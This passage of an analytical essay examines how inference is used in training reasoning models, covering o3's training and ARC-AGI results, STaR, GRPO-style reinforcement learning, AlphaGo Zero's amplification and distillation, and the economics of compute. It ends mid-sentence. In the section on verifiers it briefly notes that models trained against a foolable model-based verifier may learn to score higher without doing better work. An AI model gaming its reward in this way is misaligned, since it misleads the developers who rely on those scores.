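If OpenAI used filtered fine-tuning, it trained a new model on o1's correct transcripts, as DeepSeek did with the models that preceded R1. If o1 solves a problem 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, in 64 attempts and almost 100% in 1,024. The new model can therefore learn from solutions to problems that o1 nearly always fails, but it has no solutions to learn from for problems that o1 never solves.

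Plain distillation trains the new model on all of its teacher's outputs, including wrong answers. In practice it overlaps with filtered fine-tuning, because developers often remove the wrong answers first, as DeepSeek did for its six small models. A developer can also use extra inference to improve the teacher's output before training the new model on it. AI Futures Project gives the example of taking the most common answer out of 1,000 attempts.

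All three can change the weights in the direction

Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where yᵢ is an attempt at problem x, π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that attempt, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The methods differ in who writes the attempts and in the factor wᵢ. In reinforcement learning the model in training writes them, and wᵢ is the advantage, as in GRPO, so failed attempts count negatively. (This leaves out the clipping and other brakes that developers add.) In filtered fine-tuning on o1's solutions, o1 writes the attempts, and wᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. In plain distillation wᵢ is 1 for every attempt, including the wrong ones. So only reinforcement learning makes use of the failures, and only reinforcement learning keeps producing new attempts as the model improves.

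McAleese's statement fits continued reinforcement learning best. It fits plain distillation from o1 worst, because a model that only copied o1 would also copy most of its mistakes. OpenAI reports that outside experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and that o3 did better than o1 at the same cost and speed.

Filtered fine-tuning is harder to rule out, because it could have been a stage that used little compute before or between rounds of reinforcement learning. R1 had such a stage, and creating its fine-tuning data took about 3% of the project's GPU-hours. OpenAI could have left a stage of that relative size out of a short announcement without saying anything false, and it would have added little to the total compute.

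If the guess that OpenAI switched to a new base model is right, such a stage is somewhat more likely for the April o3. OpenAI couldn't have carried o1's weights over to GPT-4.1, so it would have had to restart the reinforcement learning or first train the new model on transcripts from an existing reasoning model. But by then those transcripts could have come from the December o3 instead of o1.

We can settle much of the choice between Ord's two scenarios without knowing which method OpenAI used, because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning already means that OpenAI was scaling up inference inside the laboratory. If o1 also wrote training data for o3, then each model's output was helping to make the next one, and progress could compound.

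### Running o3 a thousand times per question

OpenAI also got o3's most famous test result through "many runs", which had nothing to do with training data from o1. The result was on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, at OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 with either 6 or 1,024 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle.

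| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens, semi-private puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle at $60 per million tokens | $20 | about $3,400 |
| The same at $600 per million tokens | about $200 | about $34,000 |
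| The same at $80 per million tokens | $27 | $4,560 |

In these runs, OpenAI used o3 itself to answer the test's questions, which is the same kind of inference that a customer buys at deployment. ARC Prize's account gives no sign that OpenAI trained anything on them. The 1,024-sample tests produced about 512,000 attempts across both sets of puzzles, roughly a tenth of the number DeepSeek generated to train R1-Zero.

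According to ARC Prize, the larger setting used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. The extra compute cut the share of unsolved semi-private puzzles from 24.3% to 12.5%. Dividing total tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt on those puzzles in both settings, which suggests that OpenAI ran the same process more often without making each attempt longer. On the public puzzles, the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per attempt in the smaller setting and 23,000 in the larger one, so the pattern is not consistent. Chollet thought that o3 might be searching among possible chains of thought, using a second model to judge them. The token counts can't confirm or exclude this, because a search could take place within each attempt.

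ARC Prize changed its dollar figures for o3 twice, although the token counts stayed the same. The original costs matched a price of about $60 per million tokens. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a total cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles with 6 samples each. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price, which was ten times higher. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported about $200 per puzzle for the smaller setting. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in a statement carried by BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of compute o3 had used. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which brought the costs most of the way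 back down.

The price revisions matter for anyone who uses this test to show how expensive inference at deployment can become. At the March price, running the semi-private puzzles at the smaller setting would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. At the latest price it costs $2,680. One entry in ARC Prize's table, $66,772 for the public puzzles with 6 samples, still appears to use the March price. At $80 per million tokens, it would be about $8,900. Even at the lowest of the three prices, each puzzle cost more than the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people to solve one.

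### The o3 that customers got

The model OpenAI released in April scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the semi-private puzzles at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, with seven unanswered puzzles counted as wrong. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier.

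OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested in December. The released model accepted images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers couldn't get as much compute per question. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but didn't train the released model directly on them. (ARC Prize's April post gives the figure as 75% of the whole "dataset", but its December post is more specific.) Rhythm Garg, who worked on o3 at OpenAI, said that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of the preview's training data and that nobody had fine-tuned the final version for the test.

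Any of these differences could have lowered the score. The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* emphasizes the tuning, citing two people involved in o3's development who said the published gains largely vanished when OpenAI turned the model into a chat version. ARC Prize's tests can't separate this effect from the effects of reduced compute or a change of base model, if there was one. But they do show that evidence about one version of o3 doesn't automatically apply to the other. The December scores are for the preview, while OpenAI's fullest statement about training compute came with the April release.

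### What is established

In the table, "documented" means that OpenAI stated something publicly or to ARC Prize, or that ARC Prize measured it. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the statements about training.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 | Documented | McAleese; OpenAI |
| o3 took about ten times o1's training compute | Documented, without absolute figures | OpenAI |
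| OpenAI ran the preview up to 1,024 times per puzzle | Documented | ARC Prize |
| The released o3 was a different model from the preview | Documented | ARC Prize |
| o1 generated training data for Orion | Reported | Unnamed source, retold by The Decoder |
| Most of the preview's gains vanished in the chat version | Reported | Two unnamed people, in The Information |
| The two versions of o3 had different base models | Inferred | AI Futures Project |
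| o1 generated training data for o3 | Inferred | Branwen; Ord mentions reports but names none |

OpenAI could settle the last claim by stating whether o3's post-training data included transcripts from o1 or another reasoning model, and how many. To show how much inference went into training, it would also need to disclose whether it started from o1's weights or a base model's, how many attempts the model made during reinforcement learning, and how long they were on average. DeepSeek has published this kind of information for each stage of R1's training. OpenAI would need to provide separate figures for the o3 preview and the released model.

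## How can running a model during training make the next one better?

Developers have four main ways to use a model's output to train a better model. They can fine-tune a model on its own successful attempts, use all of its attempts for reinforcement learning, or have it write or select text for pre-training a new base model. They can also repeatedly boost a model with extra inference and train it to match the boosted version. DeepSeek combined the first two methods to make R1, and OpenAI may have done the same for o3. The last method produced the strongest Go program of 2017, but it's unclear whether it can work for language models.

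### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

The simplest method is to keep the attempts that reached the right answer and train on those. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes such a procedure, called the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a pre-trained model, a set of problems with known answers, and a few worked examples that show the model how to write out its reasoning.

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for every problem.
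2. Software keeps the attempts whose answers are correct.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on them.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats until scores stop rising.

Step 3 restarts from the original model each time to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Zelikman and colleagues tried the procedure on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it scored 72.5%, 12.5 points more than the same model trained to give answers directly and about as good as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. On sums, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written-out steps.

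Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. In 200 attempts it will produce about 4 correct solutions, and the chance that it produces none is 0.98^200, or 1.8%. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the developer generates 2 million tokens to get 40,000 tokens of training text. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token and training takes 6N, so generating the attempts takes about 17 times as much compute as training once on the 4 solutions. The two would take equal compute if a third of the attempts succeeded.

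Training on the 4 solutions makes the model more likely to produce the steps in them. It might then solve this problem 20% of the time, and it may also do better on related problems. In the second round, it can find a few solutions to some problems that it failed every time in the first, so it can work its way up to harder ones.

But the model could already produce all 4 solutions, though rarely. Fine-tuning makes it produce solutions like them more often. It learns nothing from the 196 failures, or from a problem on which all 200 attempts failed. If a solution depends on a theorem that the model doesn't know and never comes up with by chance, more rounds won't help.

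The filter also checks only the answer, so it lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. On a question with five options, random guessing in the other 196 attempts would give about 39 correct answers, so nine-tenths of the text that passed the filter would be worthless as reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, the same guessing would give a correct answer only about once in every five sets of 200 attempts.

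Zelikman and colleagues partly addressed the problems a model never solves by telling it the correct answer, asking for reasoning that led there, and then training on that reasoning as if the model had received no hint. GPT-J had solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums from worked examples alone, and with hints it improved especially quickly. But reasoning written backwards from an answer may only justify it, without showing how to find it.

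### Reinforcement learning on every attempt

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, and it updates the model much more often. One openly documented example is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. Each round of its training used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, followed by eight updates to the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The developer then has to generate new attempts with the updated model, because the old ones show what an earlier version would have done.

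INTELLECT-2's developers used a variant of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, in which the model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all get the same reward. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of failing entirely (0.98^16), which wastes the inference spent on it. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call groups with identical rewards "degenerate" and note that a substantial part of the research on more efficient reinforcement learning aims to avoid them.

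This effect can determine whether training works. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public set of math problems, its rewards barely improved. They then kept only the problems the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and the rewards rose significantly. The problem with a 2% success rate would most likely have been excluded, since the chance of failing all eight attempts is 85%. Filtered fine-tuning with hundreds of attempts can learn from problems that reinforcement learning with small groups of attempts can't, which is one reason to use both.

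The main INTELLECT-2 run also filtered problems during training. The system kept generating attempts until it had a full batch of groups with mixed results, and only then updated the model. Each update therefore takes more inference, and the amount grows with the share of problems that are too easy or too hard for the model.

### Writing and selecting text for pre-training

A reasoning model can also supply text for the next base model. Ord describes a developer who has the model write many proofs and programs, tests them, and adds the best to the pre-training dataset. For subjects without a clear test, the model could write many essays, edit them intensively and score them for originality, insight and accuracy. It could also read human-written text and discard the poor parts. Ord cites an estimate that the internet holds about 30 times as much unused text as went into GPT-4, so keeping even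 a small share would add a lot of training data.

Developers would have enough compute to generate this data. Suppose a developer wants a tenth of its pre-training tokens to be synthetic, uses a model of the same size to write them, and keeps one token in ten. It must generate as many tokens as the whole dataset contains, which takes a third of the compute used for pre-training. If the model also writes ten tokens of private reasoning for each token of finished text, generation takes more than three times the compute of pre-training.

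Ord cites two court cases as evidence that good text is scarce. Court documents show that Meta trained on LibGen, a Russian repository of copyrighted books, because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level otherwise. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. The cases show how much companies value good human writing, but they don't show that a model's writing can replace it. If it could, Meta probably wouldn't have needed the books.

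Second-hand accounts suggest that OpenAI trains new models on text generated by its earlier ones. A blog post, *feel agi yet* (2025), says that OpenAI used o3 to generate training data for GPT-5, and credits the explanation to Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher. *Inside GPT-5*, the newsletter Forward Future's summary of its interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, describes model-generated data as a growing substitute for human-written text, especially in coding, but the wording is the newsletter's, not Chen's. Neither account makes clear whether the text was used in pre-training or post-training, or how much inference OpenAI used for each item it kept.

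Companies that publish their models' weights have been more specific. DeepSeek documented that R1-Zero and an intermediate model wrote much of the text used to train R1. Jaghouar and colleagues used an older DeepSeek model to choose the problems for INTELLECT-2, so that model's inference influenced the training without supplying any of the text. These examples make it likely that a company with a good reasoning model will use it to prepare data for the next one. But both come from post-training, so they provide little evidence about whether such data would revive pre-training.

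### Repeated amplification and distillation

Synthetic text for pre-training would mostly let developers resume the kind of scaling they already did. Ord thinks a repeated version could speed progress up. Starting from a model M₀, the developer

1. amplifies M₀, giving it enough extra inference to perform better than it otherwise would;
2. distils the result, training a model M₁ to produce output of that quality without the extra inference;
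3. amplifies M₁, distils the result into M₂, and continues.

Each round helps only if amplification adds more than distillation loses. If extra inference raises a model's rating by 300 points and the distilled model falls 200 points short of the amplified one, the round produces a model rated 100 points higher than the last. Progress stops once the gain from amplification shrinks to the size of the loss, so amplification has to keep working as the models improve.

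Thomas Anthony and colleagues developed this method for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and called it "expert iteration". The slow "expert" is a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. A fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate the expert's choices and then guides the next search, so the expert improves too. Expert iteration partly inspired STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, which compares answers with known ones instead of using a search. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, arrived at the same idea independently, and Ord takes the word "distillation" from him.

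### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind used this process in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a neural network with random weights. For any position s, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value v, an estimate of who will win.

Monte Carlo tree search amplifies the network. The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move. In each one, it starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move and

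U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves b in that position, and c is a constant. U favours moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. As N grows, U shrinks and the choice depends more on the simulation results. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, written π, and chooses its move from them.

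To distil the search, training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is +1 or −1 depending on who won the game. The first term pulls the network's value towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities p towards the search's π. (The third, with a different constant c, keeps the weights small.) If the network gives a move 5% and the search then spends half of its simulations on it, the network learns to give that move closer to 50% in such positions. The next search starts from the better guess.

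In each cycle, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds per move. Meanwhile, training drew positions from the latest 500,000 games and produced a new candidate network every 1,000 training steps. Each candidate played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55%. This test kept a worse network from generating the next games.

Silver and colleagues ran the process twice, but Ord merges the two runs into one. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. The second run started from random weights with a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games, or 1,160 batches of 25,000 games. Ord infers that there were the same number of rounds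 of amplification and distillation, but there were fewer if some batches passed without a candidate good enough to take over.

After training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network ran once per move and played the move it gave the highest probability, which earned a rating of 3,055. That made it nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 with a search spread over 176 GPUs.

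Search still added 2,130 points after training had finished, with five-second searches about 12 times as long as those used in training. Inference therefore contributed to AlphaGo Zero's playing strength both during training, when searches improved the network, and during play, when further search made the program far stronger than the network alone.

Inference also took almost all of the training compute. Assuming games averaged about 200 moves, the second run needed 29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 evaluations per move, or about 9×10^12 network evaluations. The network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6×10^9 positions. If learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, as the 2N and 6N rules imply for language models, the search used nearly 500 times as much compute as the learning.

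### Why Go suits the method

AlphaGo Zero was programmed with the exact rules of Go, so it could look ahead by computing exactly which position follows any move, and it could score every finished game with certainty. Even two players moving at random produce a winner, so the program could learn from its first games. By contrast, when a language model fails a problem in all 200 attempts, its developer has no correct solution to train it on.

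Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent's strength always matches the player's. A group of games will therefore contain both wins and losses however good the program becomes. A set of mathematics problems, by contrast, doesn't get harder as the model improves, so the developer needs new ones once the model solves them all. DeepMind could generate as many games as its chips allowed without collecting any data from people.

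Search is also easier in Go than in text, which helps explain why it failed when DeepSeek tried it with a language model. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including a pass, and most games end within a few hundred moves. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, thousands of times in a row.

### What the methods need to work for language models

Developers first need a verifier that is hard to fool. For INTELLECT-2, software checked mathematical answers and ran programs against tests. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit to programs that passed only some of the tests, because partial credit could have rewarded a model for memorising the public tests. For essays, legal advice or research plans, the verifier would probably be another model, which is easier to fool, as DeepSeek found with its reward for helpfulness. Repeating the process could teach each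 new model to score a little higher without doing better work. Ord accepts that the process may work in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere.

The developer also needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time. Jaghouar and colleagues collected 285,000 tasks, 259,000 of them mathematics problems, and filtered them by difficulty. As the model improves, some of the remaining problems become too easy and others come within reach. To continue for many rounds, the developer needs a steady supply of harder problems with answers that software can check. The model could write new problems itself, but something else would have to establish the correct answers.

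Distillation must also preserve most of what amplification gained. DeepSeek lost little when it fine-tuned its base model on an intermediate model's text, but the resulting model still needed thousands of tokens per answer. In Ord's loop, M₁ must match the amplified model "without doing extensive reasoning", and R1 provides no evidence that this is possible. Some reasoning may be impossible to compress this way, just as most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers without writing down intermediate steps. The loop could still work with a weaker kind of distillation, in which each model reasons at the same length as its predecessor but reaches better answers.

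Finally, the solutions used for training need to be varied. Suppose a quarter of the correct solutions to the 2% problem use an unusual method. If the developer trains on only 4 solutions, the chance that none uses it is 0.75^4, or 32%. The model then learns to favour the common method, and the unusual one becomes rarer in the next round. After many rounds the model may have only one approach left, and more sampling will not help with a new problem that needs a different one.

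AlphaGo Zero's designers guarded against this by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. They also had the program choose its first 30 moves in proportion to how often the search had visited each option, instead of always playing the most-visited one. For text, *feel agi yet* suggests adding synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it, and claims that each generation should then improve as long as its teacher is stronger than the previous one. This is too optimistic as a general rule because it assumes that the new teacher will be stronger.

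INTELLECT-2's preliminary training runs all failed in a different way. The entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell at first but began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. The developers could delay the collapse by changing the settings, and rewards rose significantly in the two main runs, which were short.

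The developers also found that their starting model, QwQ-32B, was less stable to train than a model made by distilling R1 into the same base model. QwQ had already been through reinforcement learning, and they suspect that each round makes the next one harder to keep stable. A comparison of two models is thin evidence, but if the pattern holds, it could limit how many times the process can be repeated on the same weights. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the base model, as STaR does, would avoid the problem.

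### Why generating takes more chip time than learning

If a developer trains once on every attempt the model generates, the 2N and 6N rules imply that generation takes a quarter of the total compute and learning takes the rest. However, generation often takes close to three quarters of the chip time.

Much of the difference comes from reading memory. INTELLECT-2's weights fill 62 gigabytes, and chips have to read all of them to generate a token. An Nvidia H100 can read about 3×10^12 bytes per second, so one chip would take about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at 10^15 FLOP per second. A chip can use each reading of the weights to generate many attempts in parallel, but it would need about 300 at once for the arithmetic to take as long as the reading. Each attempt also needs its own record of earlier tokens, which takes up memory and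 has to be reread at every step.

When the model learns from a finished attempt, all the tokens already exist, so one reading of the weights can serve thousands of them. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that training processes complete sequences, while the number of sequential steps in generation grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

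The rest of the difference comes from waiting, because in ordinary, synchronous training the update can't start until the last attempt in the batch is finished. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a training step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds and the last took about 123 seconds. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the first GPU to finish its share of a batch sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

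The measured share of training spent generating answers varies mostly with their length. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time per step when answers were fairly short and 58% when the same system produced long chains of thought. *EfficientRollout* reports 58–71% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72% for two other training set-ups. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70% of resources with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. With the same limit, *History Rhymes* measured 84% for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

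At 70% of a step's time, generation takes more than twice as long as everything else in the step combined. Since it involves a third as much arithmetic as learning, the chips must do at most a seventh as much arithmetic per hour while generating as they do while learning. Counting FLOP therefore understates the share of a reinforcement learning budget that goes to inference.

These papers come from people who build faster generation systems, so they have a reason to study set-ups where generation is slow. Developers can also speed generation up. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* tests having a fast drafter propose several tokens, which the full model then checks together. This made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and the whole training step about 1.4 times as fast. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that generates and learns at the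 same time on separate groups of GPUs, which means the model learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself. In a test for INTELLECT-2 with a small model, using attempts up to four updates old did no measurable harm.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference for INTELLECT-2 took 4.5 times as many FLOP as training. At 2N FLOP per generated token and 6N per trained token, the developers would have trained on only about 7% of the tokens they generated. Discarding uninformative groups accounts for some of this, but a 93% rejection rate seems high for problems already filtered by difficulty, so the reported ratio may be based on the chips' capacity rather than the computation they performed.

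INTELLECT-2's inference also ran on computers that volunteers connected over the internet, and only the learning needed a central cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues say this kind of inference can run on consumer-grade GPUs. Ord expects that scaling inference at deployment will reduce the need for huge data centres, but INTELLECT-2 suggests that inference during training can be spread out too.

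## When is it cheaper to train an ability in than to compute it at every use?

A developer pays for amplification on every request but for distillation only once, so the choice depends largely on how many requests will need the ability before the model is out of date.

### The break-even number of queries

Let c be the cost of an ordinary answer, k the factor by which amplification multiplies that cost, and D the one-off cost of distilling the amplified ability into the model. Answering n queries costs nkc with amplification and D + nc with the distilled model. The two costs are equal at

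n* = D / ((k − 1)c)

and training is cheaper for any larger number of queries.

A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2×10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If amplification multiplies this by 100 and distillation takes 10^24 FLOP, the break-even point n* is 10^24 / (99 × 2×10^14), or about 50 million queries. The table keeps c the same and varies the amplification factor and the distillation compute.

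| Amplification k | D = 10^22 FLOP | D = 10^24 FLOP | D = 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 million | 560 million | 56 billion |
| 100 | 500,000 | 50 million | 5 billion |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 5 million | 500 million |

These figures count only the queries that need the ability. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. The figure is old, but it equals 100 million answers a day if each answer is 1,000 tokens long. If all of them used the ability, the compute saved would match the compute spent on training in half a day. If one in 1,000 did, this would take 500 days, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the model by then.

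D is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Suppose the developer collects M amplified answers and fine-tunes the model once on each. Collecting them takes Mkc of compute and, by the 2N and 6N rules, training on them takes about 3Mc. The break-even point is then M(k + 3)/(k − 1) queries, which for k = 100 is 1.04M. Training therefore saves compute once customers ask slightly more questions than the developer trained on. For the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for R1, the break-even point would be about 830,000 queries. If the developer has to discard nine out of ten amplified answers, it rises about tenfold.

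This is a best case, because it leaves out failed experiments and assumes that fine-tuning alone is enough. But D can be small compared with pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, some post-training improvements help as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, for less than 1% of the original training cost.

### When distillation loses quality

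The formula assumes that the distilled model does as well as the amplified one while using only the compute of an ordinary answer. R1 didn't meet this condition, since it still needed thousands of tokens per problem. If the distilled model needs j times the ordinary compute, the break-even point becomes D / ((k − j)c). In the example with k = 100, that is 56 million queries for j = 10 and 100 million for j = 50. The extra compute has little effect on the break-even point until j gets close to k.

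The distilled model might also match the amplified one on only a share q of the queries. If a verifier catches the failures, the developer can rerun those queries with full amplification, for an average of c + (1 − q)kc per query. Training then breaks even after D / ((qk − 1)c) queries, which is 63 million for q = 80% and 102 million for q = 50%.

If nobody catches the failures, having more customers doesn't help. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the extra compute for one amplified answer costs about 11 cents. If the distilled model is wrong one percentage point more often, the saving disappears once the average mistake costs more than $11. Mistakes in news summaries rarely cost that much, but mistakes in contracts easily could.

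### How much inference replaces how much training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much inference compute additional training compute can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The models varied in size and training length, and he saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He rated the snapshots by playing 1,024 matches between each pair, and set perfect play at zero on the rating scale.

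Training used a search of 64 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones then tested selected snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 positions. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position.

The result surprised Jones, who had thought that play needed much less compute than training. A search uses so little compute compared with a training run that making it 15 times longer adds almost nothing for one game. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The exchange rate therefore relates multiples of two very different amounts of compute, and which increase uses more in total depends on the number of games played.

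In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) collected evidence on five techniques. They extended Jones's Hex experiment and found that the rate at which search and training can replace each other depends on how good the player already is. For weak players, about 40 times more search replaced ten times more training. For strong players, 40 times more training cut the search needed by only a factor of about 13. Near perfect play, players needed both, so neither could replace the other.

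For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that:

- training a smaller model on more text, or "overtraining", can cut inference to a fifth for about 16 times as much training compute;
- sampling many answers, when checking them is expensive, can save a factor of 10 in training for about 28 times as much inference;
- sampling with cheap checks, such as automatic tests for programs, can save a factor of 1,000 in training for a million times as much inference.

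They have little confidence in the last estimate, which extrapolates results from AlphaCode, a programming model, over twice the range of the data. On a mathematics benchmark, extra samples eventually stopped helping. As a rule of thumb, they expected a developer to cut training compute by a factor of 10 on most language tasks by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no estimate for chain of thought, because in 2023 people either prompted a model to reason or didn't, so there was no range to measure. Ruiloba Portilla has since filled this gap with data on reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of 14. Either figure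 fits the 2023 rule of thumb. However, he compared different companies' models, so the results also reflect differences in data and methods. He also counted tokens rather than compute, and each token takes less compute on a smaller model.

Since o1 and R1, companies have sold long chains of thought to ordinary customers, which fits less well with another expectation from 2023. Villalobos and Atkinson thought companies would keep inference low in widely used models, and that stronger versions using more inference wouldn't be available at scale.

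### Fixed models and new ones

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small model with extra inference could match a larger one for the same total compute. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They fine-tuned it either to revise its own answers or to score each step of a solution, so that software could search for the best solution. They also sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five difficulty groups by how often the model was right.

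The comparison was with a model about 14 times larger that gave one answer without any extra inference. A model M times larger costs M times as much both to train and to run. For the same total, the small model can multiply its inference by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens generated at deployment divided by the number used in pre-training. The second term is the saving on training, spread over all the queries. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. With M = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal inference at R = 0.16, 63 times at R = 0.79, and only 16 times at R = 22.

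On easy and medium problems, or with few queries, the small model with extra inference usually did better. On hard problems, or with many queries, the larger model usually did. On the hardest problems, extra inference barely helped at all. Choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty also mattered, and used up to four times less compute than simply sampling answers and picking the one with the best score. (The comparison leaves out the compute needed to estimate the difficulty.)

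Later studies of fixed models found even larger effects. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the same 500 problems, though the best method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no method was always best. So k depends on the task, the model and the method, and a developer can't look up a single value for it.

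Gwern Branwen objects that Snell and colleagues treat the models as fixed. If a laboratory keeps training new models on output produced with extra compute, an ability that takes 1,000 times the normal compute today may take 100 times with the next model and eventually no extra compute. He also objects to their use of average performance, because he expects the hardest problems to be worth the most money. He considers Jones's results more relevant, because Jones trained many models and AlphaZero learns from its own searches.

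The second objection is partly mistaken, since Snell and colleagues do report results by difficulty, and they agree with Branwen that the hardest problems need a better model. The first is correct about the experiment, but they had proposed distilling the improved answers back into the model as future work. They also noted that self-improvement usually needs far fewer tokens than pre-training, the condition under which their small model did best. Their results therefore support using heavy inference to produce training data. Their comparison is also the right one for a customer deciding whether to pay for longer answers today, because that customer has a fixed model.

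Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, no longer take the model as given. They choose its size N, its training tokens D_tokens and the number of samples s together, using a formula for the error:

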